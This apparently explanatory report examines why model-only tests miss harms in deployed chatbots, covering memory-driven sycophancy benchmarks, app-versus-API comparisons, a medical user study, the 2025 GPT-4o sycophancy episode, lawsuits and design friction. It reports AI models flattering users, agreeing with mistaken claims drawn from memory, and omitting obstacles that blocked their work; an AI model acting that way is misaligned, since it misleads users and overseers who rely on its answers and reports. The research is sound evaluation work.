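On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it received the full conversation. When it received extracted notes, it switched 18.1% of the time with Zep, 34.3% with MemOS and 41.2% with Mem0. On science and medical questions, the rate never exceeded 4%, with or without notes.

Bensal and colleagues attribute much of the increase to the extraction step, which can keep the user's mistaken claim and drop the assistant's correction. When the assistant in the earlier conversation criticised the user's view instead of supporting it, sycophancy on moral questions fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep but hardly changed with Mem0. If the user then admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The wording used to present the notes to the model had a smaller effect.

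A company could therefore make its product several times more sycophantic by changing its memory software, without changing the model. Testers can measure this without human participants, but they have to run the product's own memory system. If they write "User is afraid of dentists" by hand and paste it into the input, they skip the step where the software writes the memory, which is where much of the damage can occur.

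Misleading memories can make weaker models less accurate even without extraction. Xiang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on factual questions after conversations containing misleading memories. Its accuracy was 49.1% with no memory and 30.6% with the full dialogue. In a simpler test, they asked each question with and without a false belief from the user's past, such as having learned at school that the Great Wall is visible from space. The false beliefs lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy from 56.1% to 40.2%.

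Most older memory benchmarks would miss this problem because they mainly test whether a system can find the right memory. In the four that Xiang and colleagues examined, the system failed to retrieve the evidence and answered wrongly in 47% to 66% of all cases. It answered wrongly despite retrieving the evidence in only about 6% to 14%.

OpenAI's published measures have a similar emphasis. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, and adherence to users' preferences from 55.3% to 71.3%. These are real improvements, but a product could improve on both measures while also agreeing with its users more often, and OpenAI said after the GPT-4o episode that memory could sometimes make sycophancy worse.

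An agent that writes to its own memory may also turn one sycophantic reply into a lasting problem. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark for whether an agent saves a user's claim to a profile or skill it will reuse.

### Facts worth remembering

Memory can also make advice better and safer. Someone planning a wedding or managing an illness doesn't have to explain everything again in each conversation, and a vegetarian doesn't have to keep rejecting chicken recipes. If Nora's memory includes the fact that the man takes a drug that suppresses his immune system, it has a good reason to tell him not to wait two weeks with a cracked tooth. In Bensal and colleagues' experiment, accurate memories led models to correct 72% to 87% of their initial mistakes on moral questions and about 40% on science and medical ones.

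A model that remembers a fact about the user still has to apply it when it matters. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tests this in five-turn conversations. In the first turn, the user mentions a severe allergy, phobia, physical limitation or trauma, along with three unimportant facts. After several trivia questions, the user asks for a recommendation about an activity that would be harmless to most people but dangerous to this user. To pass, the reply must acknowledge the risk and take it into account, but it doesn't have to advise against the activity.

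Each of the five versions of the test has 337 cases. Across ten models, the average pass rate was 75.1% when only the user's needs were involved. It fell by 22.4 points when the user mentioned one other person who loved the dangerous activity. With three such people, it was 43.2%. For example, a model might remember that the user has a severe peanut allergy and still recommend Pad Thai because the user's partner loves it.

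In a version with two other people, adding a sentence that asked six models to consider the user's "personal risks, sensitivities and constraints" raised their average pass rate from 47.8% to 94.6%. Asking them to be "helpful and harmless" raised it only to 51.5%. A company could put the more specific sentence in its system prompt without retraining the model, so a test of the model alone may underestimate how safely the product uses health information.

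CURATe is relevant to long-term memory but doesn't test it, because the important fact is in the same conversation as the question and the product never has to save or retrieve it. The benchmark's results are also for models from 2024. One of those models, LLaMA 3.1 405B, was the judge and got the highest overall score, 88.4%, so its lead is hard to trust.

A product could do well on CURATe by using every fact it has about the user, relevant or not. PersistBench tests both whether a model misuses memories and whether it fails to use helpful ones. It includes 200 cases in which an irrelevant memory might distort the model's answer, 200 in which a memory might make the model sycophantic, and 100 in which the model should use what it remembers. Among 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on the irrelevant-memory cases, almost 98% on the sycophancy cases and 16.5% on the cases where the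 model should use its memory.

The sycophancy figure doesn't mean that nearly every reply in ordinary use is sycophantic. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find cases that made models fail, then kept the ones that also worked on other models. They also generated three replies to each sycophancy question and counted a failure if any one of them was bad. If each reply independently had a 26% chance of being sycophantic, the reported rate would be

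1 − (1 − 0.26)³ ≈ 59%

which is what GPT-5.2, the best model on this part of the test, scored.

The benchmark is better evidence of a trade-off. Pulipaka and colleagues tested giving models only the memories that closely resembled the question. At the strictest setting they report, the average failure rate fell from 50% to 0% for irrelevant memories and from 88% to 14% for sycophancy, but the rate of failing to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. At that setting, Nora would flatter the man less but would probably also fail to take his immune system into account. A sycophancy score for a product with memory should therefore be reported with a score like CURATe's.

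### Being remembered

These experiments all measure the model's replies. Much less controlled evidence exists on how people respond when a language-model chatbot remembers them, and psychology gives reasons to expect effects in opposite directions.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025) examines whether people would rather disclose things to a chatbot with a lasting memory, like a friend who knows them well, or to one without, like a stranger on a train they will never see again. Its user study found that presenting a chatbot as lasting or temporary can affect how people perceive disclosing things to it. Participants' beliefs about the chatbot's capacity for emotion encouraged some to open up and discouraged others.

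Of the user studies here, this one comes closest to testing the display alone, because a company can describe a chatbot as forgetful whether or not it forgets. But it measured perceptions of disclosure, not reliance on the chatbot.

Interviews and surveys have found similarly mixed reactions. Participants in *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, said that continuity sometimes worked well but that companions also brought up things they didn't want to hear about. *Interaction Context* cites research in which people tried language models trained on their own social media posts, and many called them creepy, invasive or uncanny. Those models imitated the person, so people may react less strongly to an ordinary memory feature that only remembers facts.

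Trust and disclosure seem to grow in some long relationships with chatbots. Fabes and colleagues cite interviews over time with users of Replika, a companion app, who came to trust it more and disclose more to it. But these interviews can't show that memory caused the change. Users who stayed may have liked the app more from the beginning, and familiarity can build trust even in something with no memory, such as a favourite radio programme.

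Such studies would be more informative if they asked users whether they noticed the memory. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), participants rated each week whether the AI seemed to remember their previous conversations, how comfortable they felt sharing personal thoughts, and whether they had acted on its advice. If memory raises trust only among people who notice it, the display may matter more than the quality of the replies. However, people who already feel close to a chatbot may also be quicker to believe that it remembers them.

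In *Beyond the Response*, Elbadawy and Kwon propose an experiment that would vary a wellness chatbot's response delay and whether it refers to earlier conversations. They expect both features to increase social presence. But their memory condition would mix two effects, because a reply that draws on past conversations is worded differently and also shows the user that the chatbot remembers.

Users may also notice that a model's wording fits them better, even if nothing tells them it is using memory. In *Interaction Context*, students compared political explanations that a model had written with and without their conversation history. In 48% of pairs, they rated the two explanations differently on how closely each matched their own views. Hiding the "Memory updated" notice therefore wouldn't fully hide the memory.

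### Four versions of Nora

An experimenter can separate the two effects by independently varying whether the model receives the stored notes and whether the user sees that Nora has kept them. The invented figures below extend the earlier example, in which a memory feature reduced the model's errors but made users more likely to follow those that remained.

| Notes supplied to the model | Memory shown to the user | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of wrong answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
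|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| No | Yes | 20 | 70% | 14 |
| Yes | No | 15 | 60% | 9 |
| Yes | Yes | 15 | 80% | 12 |

The model had improved, but a company that compared only the last column of the first and last rows might conclude that memory had made it worse.

The first two rows show the effect of the notice alone. Nora gives the same answers in both, but users who see the notice follow 14 wrong answers instead of 10 because they believe that Nora knows them. The last two rows show the notice's effect when the replies really are personalised. The notice again raises the share of errors that users follow by 20 points, but it adds only three bad decisions because there are fewer errors to follow.

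Comparing the first and third rows isolates the effect of the notes themselves. With the notes, the answers improve, and users follow 9 mistakes rather than 10, even though they find the remaining mistakes more convincing. Among users who see that Nora remembers (the second and fourth rows), supplying the notes reduces the number from 14 to 12.

Testers can measure the fall from 20 errors to 15 without human participants by running the product's memory system and grading the replies. They need only two sets of replies, because the model never receives the notice. They do need human participants to measure the figures in the last two columns.

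Nora mustn't mention the man's fear of dentists in the "not shown" versions, since that would reveal the memory. The replies therefore have to use the notes without referring to them. An experimenter who wants to test "I know dentists worry you" should do so separately, as a change to the wording. Participants would also need an earlier session in which they tell Nora something, so that the second version could truthfully display "I've saved what you told me last week" even though the model doesn't receive that information.

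In this example, the safest version supplies the notes but hides them from the user. That would be a poor product design, because users who don't know that Nora has recorded something false about them can't correct it, and they may feel deceived if they find out. *Interaction Context* suggests displaying the memory profile and marking which details shaped each reply. This might make people check the advice more carefully, or it might impress them as much as the plain notice did. An experimenter could test this by adding the display as a fifth version.

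Outside testers can already make part of the comparison in ChatGPT. OpenAI lets users choose whether a temporary chat draws on their existing memories, and these chats don't create new ones. A tester could ask the same questions with and without memories and grade the replies. The tester would first have to remove any custom instructions and plugins, because personalisation in a temporary chat covers those too.

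## Whether model-only tests miss harms of the deployed product

A tester can find out whether memory changes ChatGPT's replies by asking the same questions with and without it. Showing that model-only tests miss a harm takes more evidence. The product's replies might be different but no worse, or people might not act on the worse ones. If people do come to harm, the cause might be how they described their problem rather than the interface. Most of the evidence from real products shows only that replies differ. A little of it shows people making bad decisions with a model that does well alone, and almost none traces a harm to a delay, voice or face in the interface.

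### One instruction, three models

Vishwarupe and colleagues tested whether the same product instructions affect different models in the same way. They gave Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout four system prompts. One set up a plain chatbot, one told the model to clarify vague requests before answering, one told it to propose a plan and wait for approval, and one told it to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Each model answered 15 questions about medicine, law and technology under each prompt, which produced 180 transcripts. Twelve of the questions left out information the model needed, and the other three were complete.

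Two coders scored each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user check its content, without knowing which prompt had produced which transcript. Where they disagreed, the lower score counted. The table gives the average scores for the 12 incomplete questions.

| Model | Plain chatbot | Clarify first | Plan and confirm | Help the user check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
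| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.25 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A company that compared the models as plain chatbots would have chosen Llama 4 Scout. If it had then added the checking instructions, its product would have scored 0.50, while one built on Claude would have scored 2.00. The differences between Llama's four scores could be due to chance (p = 0.063), but Claude's rise almost certainly isn't, because all 12 of its replies with the instructions got the top score.

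GPT-4o's result is harder to believe, because the instruction to state its confidence and assumptions is easy to follow, yet had no effect. The paper calls GPT-4o "saturated", but a score of 0.33 out of 2 leaves plenty of room to improve. With only 12 replies per prompt, the test could also have missed a small change. Anyone repeating the experiment should start with this model.

More help with checking isn't always better. People who see the same list of caveats under every answer may stop reading it. Averaged over the four prompts, Claude scored 0.75 on the complete questions and 0.79 on the incomplete ones, so it offered about as much help when the user had already supplied all the information needed. The scoring didn't distinguish useful checks from unnecessary ones.

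The stress test is good evidence that a company can misjudge its own product if it relies on a score for the bare model. But the test varied only the instructions, and the coders scored transcripts. No users took part and the display never changed, so this was still a model-only evaluation, run with a product's instructions.

OpenAI reported a similar effect in one of its own products in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two tests of whether a model mentions obstacles that blocked its work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. As with Anthropic's instructions for claude.ai, a test without them would overstate the problem for Codex users but give the right warning to a company building on the bare model. A transcript is nearly enough evidence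 in this case, because a programmer can't respond to an obstacle that the model never mentions.

### The same question through the app and the API

An outside tester usually can't see a product's instructions, but can send the same question to the app and the API and compare the answers. Wang and colleagues did this and found that apps scored 3.4 points lower on average. To rule out changes in the models over time as a cause, they used software that prepared each question in every app and API session, then submitted all the copies within seconds of each other. They repeated this five times.

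Some of the gaps the researchers found between API and app scores could change a buyer's decision. On BBQ, a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the app (90.8% to 93.9%). Across all nine benchmarks, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 4.6 points lower in the app than through the API, which is about as large as the average difference between the GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 models through the API.

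The apps were also slightly less consistent. When the researchers asked the same question twice, the two answers were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time in the apps and 96.9% of the time through the API.

Whether an app scores worse than the API can depend on whether web search is on. Encarnación and colleagues tested GPT-5.3 Instant on SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test. Without search, the app got 85.9% right and the API 88.5%. With search, the app got 84.4% and the API 80.6%. The study also found that much of the disagreement between app and API answers was ordinary randomness. On BBQ without search, an answer from the app and one from the API disagreed 13% of the time, but two answers from the app disagreed 10% of the time, and two from the API 8.9%. A tester who asked each question only once would therefore attribute to the app many differences that would have appeared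 anyway.

Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, compared the ChatGPT app with the API using 50 questions that patients had asked an online medical service. They asked each question three times through the app and three times through the API, using two versions of GPT. They left the API's system prompt empty and turned off or avoided the app's memory.

| Feature of the reply | GPT-5.3, API | GPT-5.3, app | GPT-5.4, API | GPT-5.4, app |
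|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 268 | 377 | 425 | 451 |
| Asks the user for more information | 54% | 76% | 76.7% | 52% |
| Says "I can't" or "I cannot" about its own role | 10% | 6% | 42% | 24.7% |

Asking for more information could matter a great deal to a patient. If Nora asks the man with the cracked tooth whether his face is swollen, the model can still send him to a dentist after he answers. An API test would have underestimated how often the app asked such questions with GPT-5.3 and overestimated it with GPT-5.4.

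The medical content varied less. The researchers listed the diagnoses, tests and referrals that each reply introduced, then calculated what share of the combined list two replies had in common. For GPT-5.3, two replies obtained the same way shared 65.3% on average, while a reply from the app and one from the API shared 61.5%. Doctors didn't judge which replies were safer, so the study can't show that either the app or the API gave worse advice.

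Pu and colleagues also found a product rule that testing the model alone could not have revealed. They selected ChatGPT Health, a version of the app for personal health questions, for all 50 of their questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight were about somebody else's health. A mother asking about her son's toothache might therefore get a different service from the one she chose. The three-way comparison is less reliable than the others because the researchers collected the Health replies in August and the rest in April. However, OpenAI's release notes listed no update to GPT-5.3 Instant between those dates.

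Evidence from personality tests is much weaker. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave seven models psychological questionnaires through both the API and the apps, and found lower hostility scores through the API. If the apps had stronger safety restrictions, one would expect the opposite. But these questionnaires are designed for people, and a model's answer about how easily it loses its temper may not predict how it treats a user.

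The timing of a model's responses within a conversation can matter as much as its average score. In the simulated conversations about delusions that Kirgis and colleagues ran in the ChatGPT app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the user to outside help about equally often. GPT-4o's referrals came mostly near the start, peaking at the fourth exchange, while GPT-5's became more frequent as the conversation went on. A user whose delusions are getting worse probably needs the later referrals more.

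One of those conversations also shows the limits of simulated users. The simulated user agreed to call a crisis line, then reported being in an ambulance and later at the hospital, and kept chatting throughout, when a real person would probably have stopped. GPT-5 replied encouragingly, as if this were plausible.

All of these comparisons are good evidence that an API score doesn't reliably predict what the app will write. They don't measure harm, because they involved no human users. They also don't test cues that exist only in the display, because the researchers compared the words and not how the screen presented them.

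### People who had the right answer on the screen

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in Britain. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people short descriptions of medical problems, drawn from ten scenarios, and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home.

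When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

With GPT-4o, about two thirds of the conversations mentioned a relevant condition at some point. This suggests that about half of the roughly 60-point gap between the model's performance alone and its users' performance arose before the model had given a useful answer, often because people left out important symptoms. The other half arose afterwards, when the model had named the right condition but people didn't include it in their own answer.

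Most of this problem did not appear when language models played the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. A simulated patient tends to report the symptoms it was given and process the whole reply. Replacing the fixed prompts with simulated conversations would have made the test more realistic, but the models would still have looked much more useful to the public than they were.

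This study is the best evidence that model-only tests can miss a failure that matters to users, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the models and measured their decisions. But the participants worked from descriptions of invented patients, and someone in real pain might describe it better or read the reply more carefully. The models also date from 2024. Newer ones may recover some of the missing symptoms through follow-up questions about them, which appeared in about half of GPT-5.4's replies in the ChatGPT app.

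The study supports testing with people, but it is much weaker evidence about the interface. Everyone with a model used a chat window, and the experiment didn't compare designs, so it can't show whether the window affected the result. People may leave out symptoms when they talk to doctors too. A company could test with people using the plainest text box available.

The failure was also partly underreliance, since people ignored correct suggestions. A face or voice that made them trust the model more might have improved their decisions, at least when the model was right. Evaluators who look only for excessive trust would miss that possibility.

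### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known testing failure involved what the model wrote. The company released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025, began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic, and published a detailed account on 2 May, according to FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025).

OpenAI had run several kinds of tests, according to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research: automated tests of capability and behaviour, safety evaluations, hands-on trials by experts, and A/B tests that measured engagement time and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a small number of real users. The results conflicted.

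- **Offline tests.** The automated evaluations, especially those of behaviour, generally looked good.
- **A/B tests.** The users who tried the update seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers.** Some thought that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update anyway. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the company's biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' impressions (Willison (2025)).

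OpenAI also admitted that it had no specific evaluation tracking sycophancy before deployment, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. A model-only test could have measured sycophancy, because flattery appears in a transcript. *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, an essay by someone whose team had built tests for dangerous model behaviour, agrees that OpenAI should have had such a test but asks what it would have shown.

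The A/B tests involved the real product and real users, but they also missed the fault. They measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like flattery. According to OpenAI's account of the update, user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and this probably amplified the change in the model. Users' approval may therefore have helped to create the fault during training and then helped the faulty model pass its last test.

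Some of the fault may have been outside the model. Georgetown Law also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account, OpenAI promised changes to both training and system prompts. A test without the launch prompt might therefore have shown less sycophancy than users saw, and a test without stored memories might have missed cases where memory made it worse.

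The episode supports good model-only testing more than it supports testing whole products, though it is sometimes cited as an argument for the latter. Running the model with the planned system prompt and counting how often it flattered users would have taken little effort and would probably have revealed the problem. A user study would have helped only if it had measured something other than satisfaction, such as whether users could still recognise a bad plan after the model had praised it.

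### What the lawsuits allege

Lawsuits over chatbots allege harm to particular people. A proved case could be direct evidence of a harm that earlier tests missed, but a complaint gives only one side's account.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Google and Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed its characters to seem like real people and failed to protect children who used them. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed. The judge was willing to treat the app as a product under liability law for claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expression within it.

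That distinction is similar, but not identical, to the one between an interface and a model's words. It could make design features such as age checks easier to challenge in court than a particular sentence. But a judge at that stage assumes that the allegations are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the ruling did not find that any feature had caused the boy's death. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this case and several others brought by families, which doesn't establish the facts either.

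Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. In their complaint, they blame a combination of design choices in GPT-4o, including a memory that kept personal details, humanlike expressions of empathy, and sycophancy. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death. Kirgis and colleagues cite the complaint's allegation that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 revealed seriously inadequate testing for behaviours that could lead to such tragedies.

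If those allegations are right, they mainly support testing the model better, because long test conversations with stored notes in the input could reveal all three features without reproducing the product's interface. Measuring how those features affect a user would require human participants, and no ethical experiment could expose a suicidal teenager to them.

A more recent case involves personalisation. In September 2026, Pu and colleagues described a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT adapted its health advice to a user's religious identity and didn't recommend immediate care when the user had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. If so, a tester who asked about the same symptoms from an empty account might have seen better advice. Pu and colleagues point out that outside researchers have no standard way to recreate users' personal settings at scale, which makes it hard for those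 researchers to check how often this happens.

Even if the family won such a case, an evaluator would still find it hard to tell what caused the harm. A court can decide that a product as a whole was defective without working out how much harm came from its memory, manner or lack of a warning. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracing the whole path from a property of the model, through its behaviour, to the effect on a person.

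### When the product is safer than the model

Model-only tests can also make a product look more dangerous than it is, because they leave out its crisis banners, break reminders and warnings. Any of these might prevent harm, though a warning protects the company more than the user if nobody reads it.

Design friction, a more forceful kind of protection, deliberately makes a product slower or harder to use so that people think before they accept its output. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (August 2026), Chen and Gero tested six such designs with 24 people. Each participant wrote eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power: one with each design, one with an ordinary chatbot and one without AI. They then rated how strongly they felt that the writing was their own, from 1 to 5. Paragraphs written with the ordinary chatbot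 averaged 2.00.

| Design | What it does | Increase in ownership |
|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | Replies only with questions | +2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Requires a prompt of at least 20 words, and limits the reply to about half the prompt's length | +1.92 |
| Less is More | Limits each reply to one sentence | +1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Shows the reply for 15 seconds at a time | +1.21 |
| User Echo | Makes users draft an answer before they see the reply | +1.04 |
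| Hold Reveal | Shows the reply only while the user holds down four keys | +1.00 |

A model-only test could detect only some of these designs. Elenchus and Less is More change what the model writes, so their effect appears in a transcript. Timer Lockout and Hold Reveal only control when the user can see the reply, so the model's answer could be identical to an ordinary chatbot's. Yet participants using either design felt more responsible for the result, partly because they couldn't copy the text and had to write their own.

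Most of the designs also helped people remember what they had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, average recall was 0.38 after using the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 after writing alone. Elenchus raised recall by 0.40 over the chatbot, while User Echo did not clearly improve it. Recall is a useful check on the ownership ratings because participants who guessed that the researchers wanted them to feel more involved could have raised their ratings, but couldn't so easily have pretended to remember more.

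Every design increased the workload and took longer on average than writing without AI. The ordinary chatbot took 3.15 minutes per paragraph, and Think Multiplier took more than twice as long. One participant got past Think Multiplier's 20-word minimum by typing long strings of single letters, and another pasted the model's earlier text back into the prompt. A company that tested only whether the restriction worked as programmed wouldn't have learned that users could satisfy it without thinking.

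Chen and Gero also tried hiding replies until after a long wait, but dropped the idea before the experiment because the wait seemed too long for a short exchange and might feel like a punishment.

The study can't show that friction reduces harm, because the participants were writing opinions rather than deciding whether to follow advice, and the researchers planted no mistakes for them to catch. Chen and Gero cite research on related measures that comes closer to showing this. Prompts to think about accuracy, for example, can improve the quality of the news people share. Researchers have also tried to preserve people's independent judgement with designs that make them pause or commit to a view before accepting an AI's recommendation.

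Reducing overreliance may also increase underreliance. In the earlier example, Nora's users followed 76 of 80 right answers and 14 of 20 wrong ones, so they made 82 correct decisions. Suppose Nora hides each answer until the user has typed a guess, and never sends the guess to the model. If users then follow 66 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones, their correct decisions fall to 66 + 12 = 78.

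The version with friction could still be the safer one. If a wrong answer tells people to ignore an infected tooth, while rejecting a right one leads to an unnecessary trip to the dentist, preventing six mistakes of the first kind may justify causing ten of the second. For other questions, friction could do more harm than good. The people in the British medical study were already overlooking correct suggestions on their screens, and a design that made them more doubtful might have left more of them at home when they needed an ambulance.

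## How a combined test can be designed, and what it costs

The British medical study tested three models in one kind of chat window, and Tan and colleagues tested three wait times with one model. Neither study could show whether an interface does more harm with one model than with another, because that requires varying both. A factorial design does this by testing every model with every version of the interface.

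### Two models and two interfaces

The simplest version has four groups. People get advice from model A or model B, and they get it either as plain text or from Nora, with the face, the voice and the nine-second wait. The main outcome is overreliance. The test could run like this:

1. The experimenters put a large bank of yes-or-no health questions to both models several times, using the product's own instructions, and doctors mark the replies.
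2. They choose 20 questions that both models answered correctly and 5 that both got wrong at least once. They save one reply from each model to each question, correct for the 20 and wrong for the 5.
3. Each participant reads about an invented patient, clicks on the question and receives the saved reply, either as text after two seconds or from Nora after nine.
4. The participant answers yes or no and says how confident they are.
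5. At the end, the experimenters reveal which advice was wrong and correct it.

Everyone assigned to model A receives the same words, so a difference between A's two groups must come from the display. Using the same questions for both models stops one model from looking safer just because its mistakes were on easier subjects, but it also leaves out mistakes that only one model makes. If both models are so good that they rarely fail on the same question, the experimenters could instruct the models to argue for the wrong answer, but people might find those arguments more or less convincing than natural mistakes. Planting more than 5 errors would yield more data per person but would teach participants to distrust the advice.

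The experimenters can then repeat the test with live replies, letting people type their own questions and follow-ups. If Nora raises overreliance by 10 points with saved replies and by 16 with live ones, the extra 6 points probably came from changes in the conversation, for example because people told Nora more and the model wrote something more persuasive. For a fair comparison, the experimenters should randomly assign people to saved or live replies within one study.

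This design tests Nora as a whole. To separate the effects of the face, the voice and the wait, an experimenter could switch each one on or off independently, which makes eight versions for each model. The total number of participants can stay the same, because every participant helps to estimate the average effect of each cue.

A smaller experiment used a similar design. Van As and co-authors gave 251 people three tasks with an online bank's chatbot, crossing two levels of human likeness with three levels of conversational performance. They deliberately included breakdowns and measured trust by questionnaire. In the task with breakdowns, trust differed significantly across the six groups. However, the study measured how people react to failures they can see, rather than overreliance on errors they can't see, such as wrong advice about a tooth that looks just like right advice.

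### Reading the four results

The table gives three invented sets of results. Each percentage is the share of wrong answers that people followed.

| Result | A, plain text | A, Nora | B, plain text | B, Nora | Average effect of Nora | Average effect of using B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 60% | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | 50% | 50% | 70% | +15 | +15 | +10 |
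| 3 | 40% | 70% | 50% | 60% | +20 | 0 | −20 |

The interaction is the effect of Nora with model B minus its effect with model A:

interaction = (B, Nora − B, plain text) − (A, Nora − A, plain text)

In result 1, Nora adds 10 points whichever model generates the text. Separate tests would have been enough, because a company could have tested the models in plain text, tested Nora only with model A, and correctly predicted 60% for the untested combination.

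The same prediction would be 10 points too low in result 2. In result 3 it would lead to the wrong choice of model for Nora, because people follow fewer of A's mistakes than B's in plain text but more of them when Nora reads the answers out. The average effect of using B in result 3 is zero, which could mislead anyone who reads only the averages.

Overreliance still has to be combined with each model's error rate. Suppose that in ordinary use A gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and B gets 10 wrong. In result 2, Nora's users would follow 10 wrong answers per hundred questions from A (50% of 20) and 7 from B (70% of 10). Model B would be the safer choice for Nora even though users follow a larger share of its wrong answers. The error rates have to come from a model-only test, because the experimenters chose how many wrong answers to include in the experiment.

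### How many people it takes

Power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, comparing two groups takes about

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the difference in standard deviations, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared over D-Squared*, suggested that researchers memorise a version with 16 on top.

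Interactions need far more people. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With N people in total and a standard deviation of σ, the average effect of Nora compares one half of the sample with the other, while the interaction compares four quarters:

standard error of an average effect = 2σ / √N

standard error of an interaction = 4σ / √N

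Twice the standard error means four times the sample for an interaction of the same size.

| Size of effect (d) | People per group, two groups | Total to detect an average effect | Total to detect an interaction of that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 126 | 502 |
| 0.25 | 251 | 502 | 2,010 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 3,140 | 12,560 |

If the share of wrong answers people follow in result 2 has a standard deviation of 30 points, Nora's average effect of 15 points is d = 0.5, and 126 people would be enough to detect it. The 10-point interaction is d = 0.33, and detecting it would take about 1,130 people.

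Gelman thinks it reasonable to expect an interaction half as large as the average effect, and detecting one that size would take 16 times the sample needed to detect the average effect. A study with 80% power for the average effect has only 10% power for such an interaction. If the interaction is statistically significant, the estimate will on average be more than three times its true size. He advises researchers to stop looking for significant interactions and accept the uncertainty. For Nora, that means reporting the full range of interaction sizes compatible with the data, even if it includes zero.

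Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns against the common practice of concluding that two conditions differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other. Nora's effect could be significant with model B and not with model A even if it is the same size with both. The blog also calculates how many people are needed to test whether something weakens an effect without removing it. If 100 people were enough to detect Nora's effect, checking whether a warning label cuts it by 70% would take 800.

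The delay study detected no effect on trust, but it could easily have missed a small one. With about 80 people per wait, Tan and colleagues had 80% power only for differences of roughly 0.45 standard deviations or more between two waits. They had planned the study around an effect equivalent to a gap of slightly over half a standard deviation between waits. Most effects of display-only cues in published experiments are smaller than that.

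Rare harms are much more expensive to detect. Suppose that a display feature raises the share of users who come to serious harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. For proportions, the formula becomes

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

which gives about 23,500 people per group. No laboratory study of chatbots comes near that.

Payments to participants are modest by comparison. Tan and colleagues paid $4 for a session that typically took 25 minutes, and kept 240 of the 343 people who finished. At the same rates, detecting an interaction of d = 0.25 would mean recruiting about 2,900 people for $11,500, and detecting one of d = 0.1 would cost about $72,000. These figures exclude doctors' time, staff and recruitment fees. A new study should lose fewer people, because nearly all of Tan and colleagues' losses came from late replies or missing logs, and a saved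 reply can be loaded before the participant needs it. Their chat software, which controls how long users wait for a reply and records what they do, is free to reuse.

Letting each participant use both interfaces would save more. If people's scores on the two correlate at 0.5, detecting an average effect of d = 0.25 takes about 126 people instead of the 502 needed with separate groups. But someone who gets similar advice first from a text box and then from Nora will probably guess what the study is about, so separate groups seem worth the extra money for a test of overreliance.

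### Decisions, questionnaires and human likeness

The experimenters should name the yes-or-no decisions as the main outcome in advance, so that they can't choose the most striking of a dozen measures afterwards. Trust questionnaires can still help explain the decisions. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose comparing users' confidence with how often they are right. If Nora's users are 85% confident and the plain-text users 70%, while both are right 70% of the time, Nora has made people overconfident without changing their decisions. Her users might be less likely to get a second opinion.

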